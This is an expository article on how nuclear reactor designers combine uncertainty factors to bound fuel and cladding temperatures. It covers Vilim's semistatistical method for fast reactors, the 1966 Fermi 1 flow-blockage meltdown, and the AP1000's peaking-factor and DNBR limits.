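Oak Ridge still applies all of HFIR's uncertainty factors at their worst values at once. Designers of sodium-cooled fast reactors gave up that practice decades ago, tried the opposite extreme, and then settled on a compromise. In *Reactor Hot Spot Analysis*, Vilim (1985) reviewed the three approaches for Argonne National Laboratory and used the compromise to calculate a final temperature for a small reactor.

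A fast reactor has no water to slow its neutrons down, so its fuel needs a larger share of uranium-235 or plutonium. Thin fuel rods, called pins, stand close together in hexagonal steel cans, and a wire wound in a spiral around each pin separates it from its neighbours. Liquid sodium carries the heat away. Sodium boils at about 880 °C at atmospheric pressure, so designers normally limit the temperatures at the middle of the cladding wall and the centre of the fuel, rather than boiling as in a water-cooled reactor.

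Hot cladding usually fails slowly, weakening and stretching under the pressure of fission gas inside the pin, so higher temperatures shorten its life. Carelli and Markley (1975), in *Preliminary Thermal-Hydraulic Design and Predicted Performance of the CRBR Core*, described the core of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a 975-megawatt demonstration plant that the United States planned for Tennessee but never completed. A new way of dividing the sodium among the assemblies lowered the cladding temperature late in life by about 50 °F. They estimated that this would yield roughly 25,000 more megawatt-days of heat per tonne of fuel, compared with an initial goal of 80,000. An unnecessary 50 °F of margin would reduce the heat obtained from each tonne by about the same amount.

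### Too cautious, then too optimistic

The oldest approach, the deterministic method, multiplies all the subfactors together, as Brondel did. Designers used it for early water-cooled reactors, and Vilim writes that it proved too conservative compared with the temperatures in finished plants.

The statistical method, at the other extreme, applies the root-sum-square rule to every deviation, random or not. Designers first applied it to Unit 1 of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant in Michigan (Fermi 1), and by Vilim's account it proved too optimistic, though Vilim gives no temperatures in support of either verdict. The method understates the effect of deviations that are biases rather than random errors. For example, if a design calculation overstates the flow to an assembly by 2 percent, the assembly always gets too little sodium, but combining this bias with a random error of 14 percent under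 the square root raises the total only from 14 to 14.14 percent.

Westinghouse adopted a hybrid, the semistatistical method, for Clinch River. Like the rule that Khalil and colleagues preferred for Egypt's reactor, it multiplies biases in full and puts random errors under the square root. Designers call the multipliers for biases direct subfactors and those for random errors statistical subfactors. The calculation has four steps:

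1. Write the temperature as the inlet temperature plus a series of rises. For the middle of the cladding wall, these are the rise in the coolant, the rise across the film next to the pin, and the rise through the outer half of the cladding.
2. Multiply each rise by all the direct subfactors that apply to it. The sum is the expected temperature once the biases are in.
3. For each random deviation, work out how many degrees it would add, and combine these amounts by the root-sum-square rule.
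4. Add two standard deviations of the result to the temperature from step 2.

If the combined error follows a normal distribution, the true temperature will stay below this two-sigma bound 97.7 percent of the time. The individual errors need not be normal as long as there are many of them and none dominates. The bound applies to the pin with the highest nominal temperature and does not directly account for how many other pins are nearly as hot, which was Judge and Bohl's general objection to the statistical rule.

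For Clinch River, Carelli and Markley quote cladding temperatures and gas pressures at two sigma, but they calculated the temperature at the centre of the fuel at three sigma, with the reactor 15 percent above its rated power. The design does not allow the fuel to melt at any time in its life. In the blanket, the ring of assemblies around the core that breeds plutonium, the three-sigma and overpower allowances raised the peak linear heat rate from 14.5 to 19.6 kW/ft, just under the 20 kW/ft limit.

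### From 1,172 °F to 1,263 °F

Vilim's example is a 39-megawatt reactor with 19 fuel assemblies of 217 pins each, cooled by an alloy of sodium and potassium. Six hinged reflectors outside the vessel, rather than control rods, close around the core to keep the chain reaction going as the fuel burns up. The hottest cladding at the start of life is at the top of the central assembly. Coolant enters at 850 °F and warms by 309 °F on the way there. The coolant film adds 7 °F and the cladding 6 °F, for a nominal total of 1,172 °F (633 °C). The film rise is small because liquid metal conducts heat well.

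The direct subfactors come first.

| Bias | Coolant rise | Film rise | Cladding rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor physics model | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Reflector position | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Flow between assemblies | 1.02 | – | – |
| Flow within an assembly | 1.03 | 1.006 | – |
| Pellet off centre in the cladding | – | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Uneven temperature around the pin | – | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Cladding conductivity | – | – | 1.05 |
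| Nominal rise (°F) | 309 | 7 | 6 |
| Rise with all biases (°F) | 351.0 | 15.6 | 6.2 |

The entries in the last row and the inlet temperature add up to 1,222.8 °F. The random deviations that follow are in degrees at three standard deviations, as Clinch River's engineers quoted them.

| Random deviation (°F at three sigma) | Coolant | Film | Cladding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps, heat exchangers and control system | 49.1 | – | – | 49.1 |
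| Flow within an assembly | 20.4 | 0.1 | – | 20.5 |
| Fissile content of the fuel | 18.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 19.4 |
| Flow between assemblies | 17.6 | – | – | 17.6 |
| Nuclear data | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Coolant properties | 4.6 | – | – | 4.6 |
| Pellet off centre | – | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Flow area around the pin | 3.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Film heat transfer coefficient | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 |
| Root-sum-square | 59.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 60.2 |

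Two thirds of 60.2 °F is 40.1 °F, the two-sigma allowance, and the bound is 1,222.8 + 40.1 = 1,263 °F (684 °C).

Vilim did not apply the deterministic and statistical methods to this reactor, but the same subfactors can be used for both. The deterministic method, which multiplies all the subfactors in full with the random ones at three sigma, gives about 1,368 °F. The statistical method, which treats the direct subfactors as three-sigma random errors and combines everything as a root sum of squares, gives about 1,211 °F at two sigma, or 157 °F less. The semistatistical result is 52 °F above the statistical one, almost entirely because the biases add 51 °F before any random errors are included.

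### Adding across or adding down

The 1,263 °F comes from the horizontal form of the method, in which the designer first adds across each row of the second table. A pellet with too much fissile material heats the coolant, the film and the cladding at the same time, so the designer adds its 18.3, 0.8 and 0.3 °F directly. The row totals have different causes, so the designer combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

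In the vertical form, the designer first combines each column into a single hot-channel factor, one each for the coolant, the film and the cladding, and multiplies the nominal temperature rises by these factors. This is convenient because anyone who has the three factors no longer needs the rows. But the designer then adds the columns directly, which gives 59.6 + 3.4 + 1.1 = 64.1 °F, compared with 60.2 °F for the horizontal form. Direct addition assumes that the worst coolant rise and the worst film rise occur in the same place, although a poor film coefficient has nothing to do with a fouled heat exchanger. Vilim proves in an appendix that the vertical form can never give a lower figure than the horizontal.

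Here the vertical result is 1,266 °F, only 3 °F higher, because the coolant column is so much larger than the others. The difference is greater at the centre of the fuel, where Vilim's horizontal bound is 2,523 °F and adding down the columns of the same table gives about 2,587 °F. The two largest errors are in the conductance of the gap between pellet and cladding (137.5 °F at three sigma) and in the conductivity of the fuel (92.8 °F). They act on different temperature rises, so the vertical form adds them almost in full. Clinch River's designers used the vertical form early on, partly for the extra margin, and later changed to the horizontal form because they considered it more exact.

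Vilim also derives a sum-of-squares form, in which every entry in the table goes under the square root separately, and treats the horizontal form as a slight overestimate of it. The derivation assumes that one deviation's effects on different temperature rises are uncorrelated, which is hard to accept for the pellet with too much fissile material. For small deviations that push every rise the same way, the horizontal form is the correct sum and the sum-of-squares form is too low. Designers do not appear to have used the sum-of-squares form, and this may be why, though Vilim found no clear reason.

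### Where the percentages came from

Some of these numbers are based on experiments at ZPPR, a low-power facility where Argonne physicists built mock-ups of proposed cores. In the seventh series, ZPPR-7, they arranged fuel and blanket assemblies in a pattern like Clinch River's and compared measured reaction rates with calculated ones. The comparison gave a three-sigma uncertainty of 7 percent in the fuel's power. Clinch River's engineers assigned all of it to nuclear data, such as the probabilities that neutrons split particular atoms. Vilim thought that the 7 percent probably also included errors in the calculation method, so a separate subfactor for the method might count them twice. In simpler French cores without control rods, calculation and measurement agreed within 1 percent at most points. Vilim's reactor falls between the two cases, and the example's value of 2 percent is an interpolation.

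Vilim also kept Clinch River's figure of 5.2 percent for fissile content, because the example uses the same method of making pellets. Manufacturers produce pellets in batches, so all the pellets in a pin may have the same error. The error then raises the coolant temperature all the way up the pin instead of averaging out from pellet to pellet.

Vilim properly adjusted Clinch River's flow-area subfactor, which was 1.019 at three sigma, before applying it to the small reactor. The adjustment used the 5/3-power relation between channel area and temperature rise, the exponent that Woodruff's friction formula gives for plates, to work back from 1.019 to an error in square metres. The same error matters less in the small reactor's channels, which are more than twice as large, so the subfactor drops to about 1.01.

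Other values have much weaker support. The 6 percent for the reactor physics model is the sum of four estimates:

- Vilim assigned a "somewhat arbitrary" 1 percent to the use of a two-dimensional model for a core with six separate reflectors.
- The model represents the reflectors as a uniform ring whose density depends on how far they have closed. Vilim assumed an error of 5 percent in this density, again "somewhat arbitrary", and a separate calculation indicated that the power would change by about 3 percent.
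- Diffusion theory is not strictly valid where the core meets the reflector, and the French comparisons suggested 1 percent for that.
- Interpolating the power of single pins from a coarser grid adds a tentative 1 percent.

Together, these four estimates contribute about 21 °F to the final answer. Vilim intended them only as placeholders until someone ran a detailed simulation or an experiment.

The allowance for coolant properties contributes little. The formula for the alloy's density came from a materials handbook and traces back, through an information centre and then an engineering handbook, to a 1948 progress report from the Naval Research Laboratory. That report gives an uncertainty of 0.8 percent but does not specify what kind. Vilim took it to be three sigma and called the choice arbitrary.

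The largest random error is also the least specific to the reactor. Fouled heat exchangers, pump performance and control errors change both the temperature and the flow of the coolant entering the core. These two changes are correlated, so they cannot be combined as separate errors by the root-sum-square rule. Clinch River's engineers simulated the whole plant with randomly chosen inputs and condensed the results into one subfactor of 1.14 on the coolant temperature rise. Vilim had no such simulation and used 1.14 "in the absence of other values", although the two plants are quite different. This subfactor accounts for two thirds of the variance in the example, and without it the bound would fall from 1,263 to about 1,246 °F.

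The source of the error also affects what the 97.7 percent means. Pellet fissile content varies from pin to pin, so a two-sigma excess would affect a few pins, but a fouled heat exchanger raises the temperature of every pin in the core. When plant-wide errors dominate, most of the remaining 2.3 percent is the chance that the whole core runs too hot.

The split between direct and statistical subfactors is a judgement. Vilim copied Clinch River's split and remarked that some errors listed there as random could be considered biases. Nuclear data is a clear case, since an error in a fission cross-section affects every pin. One can still defend combining it statistically, because the designer does not know the sign or size of the error, and all such unknown biases are unlikely to be unfavourable at once. Vilim suggested much the same reason.

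A subfactor can also change while the reactor stays the same. The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) was a sodium-cooled test reactor at Hanford in Washington State. In *Pretest Predictions for FFTF Reactor and Primary Loop Transient Natural Circulation Test*, Nutt and Heck (1980) predicted temperatures for a November 1980 test in which the reactor would shut down from 5 percent power with the primary pumps off, leaving the sodium in the primary loops to circulate only by buoyancy. They raised the subfactor for power measurement from 1.087 to 1.200 at three sigma because the reactor had never run at high enough power to calibrate that measurement well. This raised the combined statistical factor from 1.114 to 1.213 and, with direct subfactors of 1.22, the hot-channel factor for the coolant from 1.359 to 1.480.

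The safety model predicted a peak of 664 °F at one thermocouple, starting from an inlet temperature of 596 °F. A separate best-estimate prediction had an uncertainty of about 15 °F in the peak temperature rise. With both predictions, the test could check the bound and the physics separately, which is useful because a measured temperature may stay under a bound only because two errors cancel.

Vilim thought that perhaps the strongest argument for the semistatistical horizontal method was the scrutiny it had received in the Clinch River project. But the plant was never finished, so nobody could compare its predicted cladding temperatures with measured ones.

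### A sixth of the way around a pin

Most of the subfactors cover a part that differs from its drawing or a formula that is slightly wrong. Two cover sub-resolution error.

The first subfactor accounts for uneven temperature around the pin. SUPERENERGY-2, the computer code Vilim used, gives one average temperature for each 60-degree sector of a pin's circumference. The cladding is hottest where the gap to the next pin is narrowest, and the wire makes the hot spots worse, but the averages don't show this. Using a more detailed analysis than Vilim's codes allowed, Clinch River's engineers concluded that the peak required a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 on the film rise and 0.8 on the cladding rise. Vilim used 1.8 and 0.8. The report does not explain why the second factor is below 1, but heat probably flows around the cladding away from the hot side, so less of it crosses the wall there.

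This is by far the largest subfactor in the example, but it adds only about 5 °F because it acts on a film rise of 7 °F. The same factor of 1.8 applied to the 309 °F coolant rise would have added nearly 250 °F. A large sub-resolution error is tolerable here because the quantity it affects is a small part of the total. The subfactor also depends on which temperature the designer is calculating. It is 1.0 for the temperature at the centre of the fuel, because heat from the whole pellet evens out the differences around its surface.

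The factor of 1.8 is a ratio from Clinch River applied to Vilim's reactor, where the pins are slightly closer together (a spacing of 1.194 pin diameters, compared with 1.24). Closer spacing tends to increase the variation around a pin, so 1.8 may be low, but even a substantial correction would change the calculated temperature by only a few degrees.

The second subfactor is 1 percent for interpolation. The neutron calculation divides the core into cells much larger than the channels between pins, and a program estimates each pin's power from the surrounding cells. For Clinch River, the engineers had determined that this step had an error of 1 percent. Vilim assumed a similar value but noted that the exact one would depend on the cell size and interpolation method. Unlike the 1.8 subfactor, this one applies to every temperature rise, including the coolant's. It adds about 3 °F, more than half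 as much as the 1.8 does.

### Copied factors

Before 1985, Argonne's Applied Physics Division used an undocumented "five factor" method. Vilim worked out that four of the factors were hot-channel factors for the coolant, film, cladding and heat flux, taken from a Clinch River table, but the meaning of the fifth remained "somewhat obscure".

Argonne's analysts had also taken the factors from the wrong columns of the table. For the film and the cladding, they used 1.168 and 1.128, which apply to the temperature at the centre of the fuel, instead of the correct two-sigma values of 1.985 and 1.918. The two lower values exclude the subfactor for uneven temperature around the pin because it does not matter at the centre, but this exclusion is not visible from the totals alone. The analysts had also left out the errors in the physics calculation and the control rod positions, which Clinch River's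 engineers had included in their nuclear peaking factors instead of the table.

Vilim calculated what each mistake did to the small reactor's cladding temperature:

| Practice | Result (°F) | Comparison (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical form instead of horizontal | 1,266 | 1,263 |
| Clinch River's subfactors instead of the reactor's own | 1,282 | 1,263 |
| Wrong columns and omitted errors | 1,247 | 1,275 |
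| All three together | 1,247 | 1,263 |

The first two practices overestimate the temperature, but the third underestimates it by more, leaving a net error of 16 °F on the unsafe side. Vilim warned that fuel designed this way might fail more often than its specification allowed.

### The plate under the core

Fuel melted at Fermi 1 for a reason that none of these methods includes. According to the NRC's page *Fermi*, the reactor's first core had a maximum power of 200 megawatts. The reactor first ran above 1 megawatt in December 1965. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) reports that in June 1966 the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium leaving others. In August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. Workers moved four assemblies to new positions to find out whether the fuel was at fault or the thermocouples were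 giving false readings.

The reactor started again on October 4. By the next afternoon it had reached about 15 percent power, and some outlet temperatures were still abnormal. The control rods were also further out of the core than they should have been at that power, and the operators did not know why. At 3:09 p.m. radiation alarms went off, and they shut the reactor down. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of another had melted, according to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013). With that fuel missing, the operators had needed to withdraw the control rods further to keep the chain reaction going.

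The cause was a set of six zirconium plates, each 0.040 inch thick, that engineers had added late in construction to protect a cone-shaped flow guide below the core from molten fuel in a meltdown. The sodium tore at least one plate loose and carried it up against the underside of the core, where it covered the inlets of the assemblies. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reported on the plate after its removal. Lochbaum later wrote that two of the six came loose.

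Costello also describes how engineers tried to prove that the crumpled plate was responsible. Calculations showed that the two assemblies could have melted at that power only if they had lost 95 and 96 percent of their flow. Engineers built a test chamber with a mock-up of the support plate on which the assemblies stood and pumped water through its holes at the reactor's flow rate. They held a model of the crumpled plate, and later the real one, against the underside of the mock-up.

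| Object | Flow blocked in two neighbouring holes |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, first attempt | 86% and 81% |
| Accurate model, second attempt | 65% and 72% |
| Same model, flattened somewhat | 97% and 97% |
| Actual plate | 88% and 28%; 90% and 30% |
| Actual plate at higher pressure | 92% and 30% |

The real plate never blocked two holes at once to the required degree. Costello still considered the results a reasonable verification, because the plate had been handled roughly during its removal from the reactor and could have had a shape that blocked the holes better during the accident. That explanation is plausible, and the flattened model shows that a plate of that size could have blocked both holes sufficiently, but this does not establish the plate's actual shape at the time.

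Sodium in an assembly with 5 percent of its normal flow heats up twenty times as much as it should, as long as it stays liquid. At 15 percent power, with full flow in the rest of the core, that is three times the rise at full power. Clinch River's hot-channel factor for the coolant was 1.264 at three sigma, or about 1.31 with the 4 percent that its engineers allowed separately for the physics calculation and the control rods. Covering a factor of 20 would have limited the plant to less than 7 percent of full power.

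Allowing for more standard deviations would not help either. In Vilim's example, one standard deviation of the cladding temperature is about 20 °F, and a twentyfold coolant temperature rise lies nearly 300 standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution gives this a probability of practically zero, yet a blockage of that size happened within ten months of Fermi 1's first operation above 1 megawatt. A tolerance calculation covers parts that are slightly too thick, too thin or too rich in uranium but in their proper places. Inspection records of pellets and orifices do not show how often a plate comes loose and lands on an inlet. The deterministic method would also have missed the plate, so Fermi 1 does not support Vilim's remark that the statistical method was too optimistic there.

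The factors could still have helped in another way, because they describe how far a healthy assembly can depart from its calculated temperature. An outlet 40 to 47 percent hotter than the others exceeds a factor like Clinch River's 1.31, even if the percentages refer only to the rise above the inlet temperature. A reading beyond the combined limit of all the listed deviations points to an unlisted cause or a faulty instrument, and the operators at Fermi 1 restarted the reactor before they knew which.

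In response, the owner removed the remaining zirconium plates. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists the main additions to the plant: flow guards on the inlets of all the assemblies in the high-pressure region of the core, a malfunction detection analyzer, and a monitor for delayed neutrons, which fission products give off after they escape from damaged fuel. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident, and in 1972 its owner decided to close it.

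Designers of current fast reactors treat flow blockage as a separate accident. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, reviewed past blockages in slides on file with the NRC. One occurred at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, where an organic pump coolant leaked into the sodium and formed carbon deposits that partly blocked 13 of 43 fuel assemblies. In September 2025, TerraPower filed the approved version of its *Partial Flow Blockage Methodology* (TerraPower, 2025), which describes the model it uses to evaluate such events at Natrium. The NRC lists it separately from the company's methods for other design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle.

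## A pressurized water reactor: how the AP1000 limits are built

Engineers used hot-channel factors to bound temperatures in the Clinch River reactor, which never ran. In a commercial pressurized water reactor (PWR), these factors must also stay within limits during operation. The licence sets the maximum values, detectors show whether the core complies, and operators reduce power if it does not. The AP1000 is a 3,400-megawatt Westinghouse PWR that has run in China since 2018 and in the U.S. state of Georgia since 2023. Its two main limits apply to F_Q, the peak local heat output of a fuel rod divided by the core average, and to F_ΔH, the total power of the hottest rod divided by that of the average rod.

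NRC rules require the fuel to survive, without damage, both normal operation and the disturbances a plant can expect in its lifetime, such as a group of control rods withdrawing by mistake. Revision 19 of Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* (June 2011) sets a 95/95 criterion for each of the two ways a rod can overheat: with at least 95% probability at 95% confidence, the limiting rods must not reach departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), and the hottest pellets must not melt.

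### From 5.72 to 15.0 kilowatts per foot

The AP1000 has 157 fuel assemblies with 264 rods each, and each rod contains 14 feet of fuel. Spreading the reactor's 3,400 megawatts of heat evenly over the total length of fuel would give 5.86 kW/ft. Westinghouse uses an average of 5.72 kW/ft, because a few percent of the heat is generated directly in the water and metal around the rods.

The definitions behind the F_Q limit come from the nuclear design chapter in Revision 16 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. Westinghouse writes the factor as a product of four terms:

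F_Q = F_XY × F_Z × F_U × F_E

F_XY is the peak-to-average power ratio within the horizontal slice of core that contains the hottest point. F_Z is the power of that slice divided by the power of the average slice. F_U is 1.05 and allows for error in the calculated power distribution. F_E, the engineering factor, is 1.03 and allows for manufacturing variations.

The limit on F_Q is 2.60. The two allowances multiply to 1.08, so the calculated peak, F_XY × F_Z, can be at most 2.40. Westinghouse assumes an axial peak of 1.61 in its reference DNB calculation, which would allow a horizontal peak of up to 1.49. The bare cylinder had an axial peak of 1.57 and a horizontal peak of 2.32. All of the improvement over the bare cylinder is therefore in the horizontal direction, where designers can arrange fuel of different enrichments and add neutron absorbers to selected assemblies.

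The F_E of 1.03 covers local variations in enrichment, pellet density, pellet diameter, absorber content and rod surface area, as well as off-centre pellets. Westinghouse combines these statistically, using the same kind of rule that gave 1.09 for the APPR-1's five tolerance subfactors. It multiplies F_U (1.05) by F_E in the formula, although it regards the underlying uncertainties as independent. Combining the two by root-sum-square would give only 1.058. Including a further 1.056 for fuel rods that bow in service would raise the result to 1.081, almost exactly the product of 1.05 and 1.03.

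The limit of 2.60 is based on many power distributions, because power shifts up and down the core as the control rods move and as xenon builds up and decays. Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, and its concentration takes hours to adjust after a change in power. Westinghouse's analysts examine several thousand cases within the permitted range of operation and draw an envelope over the highest local power at each height. The limit covers the worst distribution that the operating rules allow, and the core is well below it most of the time.

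A physical limit follows directly:

5.72 kW/ft × 2.60 × 1.01 = 15.0 kW/ft

The 1.01 allows for a 1 percent error in the measured power of the whole reactor. That error is a bias shared by every rod, so it stays outside the statistical combination.

A pellet can run well above the 15.0 kW/ft limit without melting, but the limit is set lower because accident calculations start from it. If a large pipe breaks and the core loses its water, the heat stored in the pellets flows into the cladding, and a pellet that starts at a higher linear heat rate stores more heat. U.S. rules require the calculated cladding temperature in such an accident to stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). According to the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, this accident usually requires a lower F_Q than any other.

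### The margin to melting

Westinghouse also considers three groups of control system failures and operator errors: control rods that move when they should not, operators who put the rods in the wrong position, and operators who do not correct a bad power distribution. It assumes that the reactor shuts down automatically only when it reaches 118 percent of its rated power. The linear heat rate in these cases is at most 22.45 kW/ft, just below the 22.5 kW/ft limit for preventing melting.

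Scaling the normal limit to 118 percent power gives 17.5 kW/ft. The distorted power shape raises the peak by a further 28 percent, to 22.45 kW/ft. This corresponds to an F_Q of about 3.33, compared with the 2.60 that applies in normal operation.

Most of the margin lies in the temperature that defines the limit, not in the gap of 0.05 kW/ft, or 0.2 percent. At 22.5 kW/ft the calculated temperature at the centre of the pellet is 4,700 °F (2,593 °C). Fresh uranium dioxide melts at 5,080 °F (2,804 °C) according to Westinghouse, which leaves 380 °F for errors in the thermal calculation.

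This margin shrinks with use because the melting point falls by 58 °F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of heat that a tonne of uranium has produced. At 60,000 megawatt-days it is 4,732 °F, only 32 °F above the calculated limit. By then the fuel has used up much of its fissile material, so it is unlikely to reach such a high linear heat rate. At higher burnup, Westinghouse lowers the permitted peak as needed to keep the centre of the fuel below its melting point.

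The design document also has a better version of the conduction formula, in which the conductivity changes with temperature:

∫ K(T) dT = f q′ / (4π)

K = 1/(11.8 + 0.0238T) + 8.775 × 10⁻¹³ T³

The integral runs from the temperature of the pellet's surface to that of its centre. K is in watts per centimetre per °C and T is in °C. The factor f accounts for the lower power at the centre of a pellet, where fewer neutrons penetrate. With f set to 1 and the pellet's surface at about 470 °C, the centre is at about 1,820 °C at 15.0 kW/ft and 2,593 °C at 22.5 kW/ft. This 50 percent increase in linear heat rate raises the temperature difference inside the pellet by 57 percent, so an error in the peaking factor changes the calculated centre temperature more near the limit than in normal operation.

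### The hottest rod at part power

The limit on F_ΔH depends on P, the reactor's power as a fraction of its rated power:

F_ΔH = 1.59 [1 + 0.3(1 − P)]

The limit is 1.59 at full power and 1.83 at half power. It rises because control rods are inserted deeper into the core at low power, which shifts power from some assemblies to others. A fixed limit of 1.59 would rule out rod positions that are harmless when the whole core is producing less heat.

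The hottest rod produces less heat at part power despite the higher limit. Its permitted power relative to the average rod at full power is P × F_ΔH, which is 1.59 at full power and 0.91 at half power. This product rises with P up to P = 1, so full power remains the most demanding case for the hottest rod. Westinghouse includes the relaxation in the settings of the automatic shutdown system that protects against DNB.

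Operators compare their measurements with a different limit, because a measured F_ΔH can be 4 percent too low. In the original design, this limit was 1.65, which is 1.59 × 1.04. In its *AP1000 Core Reference Report* (2014), Westinghouse raised the 1.59 to 1.654 and the 1.65 to 1.72. The change accompanied a new loading pattern for the first core that loses fewer neutrons. The old pattern put the most enriched fuel at the edge of the core, where many neutrons escape. The new one puts low-enriched fuel there, as later fuel cycles do, and concentrates the power slightly more. The calculated F_ΔH with the control rods withdrawn rose from 1.40 to 1.44 at the start of the first cycle, and from 1.33 to 1.38 at the end.

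The new pattern would have met the old limit too, since 1.44 with a 4 percent allowance is 1.50. The higher limit gives room for future loading patterns. To justify it, Westinghouse repeated the accident calculations with the higher F_ΔH as an input and reported that the DNB criteria were still satisfied. The fuel's heat tolerance did not have to change. F_ΔH limits are in this sense assumptions of the safety analysis, and the plant must operate within them.

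### From test scatter to a limit of 1.14

A departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) slightly above 1 may not be safe, because correlations predict the critical heat flux imperfectly. Engineers measure a correlation's error by testing electrically heated rod bundles with the same spacing and support grids as the fuel. They raise the power until a rod's temperature jumps, then divide the heat flux at that point by the heat flux the correlation predicts for the same conditions. Each test yields one ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux, M/P.

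Let m be the average of these ratios and s their standard deviation. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, a lower 95/95 bound on M/P is m − ks, and the DNBR limit is its inverse:

DNBR limit = 1 / (m − ks)

With an unlimited number of tests, k would be 1.645, because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. A limited number of tests leaves m and s uncertain, so k must be larger to give 95 percent confidence. For 200 tests k is 1.837, and for 20 tests it is 2.396.

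Suppose 200 tests give an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.067. The bound is 1 − 1.837 × 0.067 = 0.877, and the limit is 1/0.877 = 1.14. With the same scatter, the limit would be 1.19 with 20 tests and 1.12 with unlimited tests. Most of the margin comes from the scatter, so more testing could reduce it only a little.

These inputs are illustrative, but 1.14 is the real limit for WRB-2M, the main correlation for AP1000 fuel. Older correlations have higher limits, such as 1.17 for WRB-2. The limit for W-3, which leaves out the benefit of the small vanes that stir the water, is 1.30 at pressures above 1,000 psia and 1.45 below that. Buongiorno gives 1.3 as the U.S. design limit, which matches the W-3 limit above 1,000 psia. A core with a DNBR of 1.25 by one correlation may therefore be safer than a core with 1.35 by another.

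A heated bundle test does not measure the temperature and speed of the water where the steam film forms, so a subchannel code supplies channel averages instead. The scatter in M/P therefore already includes the error of using these averages in place of the true conditions at the rod's surface. This bounds the error without resolving the local conditions, but only if the reactor calculation averages in the same way. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* states that its subchannel code, VIPRE-01, treats steam, turbulent mixing and sideways flow in a way consistent with the treatment used to derive the correlation limits.

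The bound also holds only within the range of the test data. WRB-2M covers pressures from 1,495 to 2,425 psia, grid spacings from 10 to 20.6 inches, and limited ranges of flow, channel size and steam content. Outside these ranges, analysts have to use another correlation with its own limit. The 2014 report replaced W-3 with two newer correlations, one for the lowest part of the fuel and one for accidents at low pressure and flow.

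Westinghouse made the AP1000's main support grids taller, from 1.50 to 2.25 inches, to reduce wear on the rods. It kept the WRB-2M correlation, which came from tests with the shorter grids, arguing that the mixing vanes, rod spacing and other important features were the same or within the tested range. This is an engineering argument for similarity, and the 95 percent confidence from the original tests does not cover it.

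The 95 percent also applies to each rod exactly at the limit. If an event brought a hundred rods to that point, about five could be expected to reach DNB. This is another form of Judge and Bohl's objection. Few rods get that close, and the AP1000 has a large additional margin at its rated power, but the design document still allows for a very small number of rod failures in service.

### Where the plant's uncertainties go

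The limit of 1.14 is for a reactor whose condition is known exactly. In a real plant, the instruments for pressure, temperature, power and flow have errors, and the calculated power distribution and fuel dimensions are uncertain.

Westinghouse's older method puts each of these uncertainties into the calculation at its unfavourable end. Its newer one, the Revised Thermal Design Procedure, runs the calculation with nominal values and raises the DNBR limit instead. Analysts need to know how sensitive the DNBR is to each quantity, the same kind of sensitivity that Khalil and colleagues calculated for Egypt's reactor. If Sᵢ is the percentage change in DNBR for a 1 percent change in quantity i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that quantity in percent, then for independent errors

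variance of DNBR = Σ (Sᵢσᵢ)²

Suppose the plant's uncertainties together give the DNBR a standard deviation of 8 percent. The 95 percent allowance is then 1.645 × 8 = 13.2 percent. The root-sum-square rule combines this with the 12.3 percent allowance for the correlation in the earlier example to give 18.0 percent, so the limit becomes 1/(1 − 0.180) = 1.22. Applying the two allowances one after the other would give a limit of 1.31.

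The 8 percent is chosen to reproduce one of the actual limits. Westinghouse's design limits for the AP1000 are:

| Use | Typical cell | Thimble cell |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone (WRB-2M) | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Most transients | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Core and axial offset limits | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A typical cell is a channel between four fuel rods. A thimble cell has an unheated control rod guide tube on one side. The core and axial offset limits define the permitted combinations of temperature, pressure, power and top-to-bottom power difference. All the design limits are provisional until a plant chooses its instruments, since more accurate instruments would justify a lower limit. The plant's owner has to repeat the calculation before loading fuel.

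Only random errors enter the statistical combination. If an instrument has a known bias, Westinghouse subtracts its effect from the DNBR directly, just as Clinch River's direct subfactors stayed outside the square root. Westinghouse also uses a DNBR limit in its safety analyses that is higher than the design limit. It reserves the difference for penalties such as the one for rod bow, which is less than about 2 percent, and for unanticipated ones.

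Each uncertainty should be counted only once. The design limit on DNBR already includes the 4 percent error in measured F_ΔH, so these calculations use 1.59, while the older method uses 1.65. Combining the old DNBR limit with the new F_ΔH would leave out the measurement error. Argonne's analysts made a similar mistake when they took factors from the wrong columns of Clinch River's table.

### Deliberately pessimistic inputs

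Brondel could list the APPR-1's engineering subfactors in one table and multiply them, but the AP1000 has no such table for the enthalpy rise. Its DNBR limit accounts for variations in the pellets, and the inputs and equations of VIPRE-01 account for the effects of flow. Several of the VIPRE-01 inputs are deliberately unfavourable.

| Input | Assumption in the DNB analysis | Why it is pessimistic |
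|---|---|---|
| Flow into the hottest assembly | 5% below nominal | The hottest assembly need not receive the least water |
| Mixing coefficient | 0.038 | Tests of this type of fuel averaged 0.059 |
| Total flow | The minimum, less 5.9% that bypasses the fuel | The most likely flow is higher |
| Power of the rods near the hottest rod | Almost as high as the hottest rod's | Cooler neighbours would leave cooler water to mix with |
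| Power shape | Worst vertical shape on the hottest rod | The two need not occur together |

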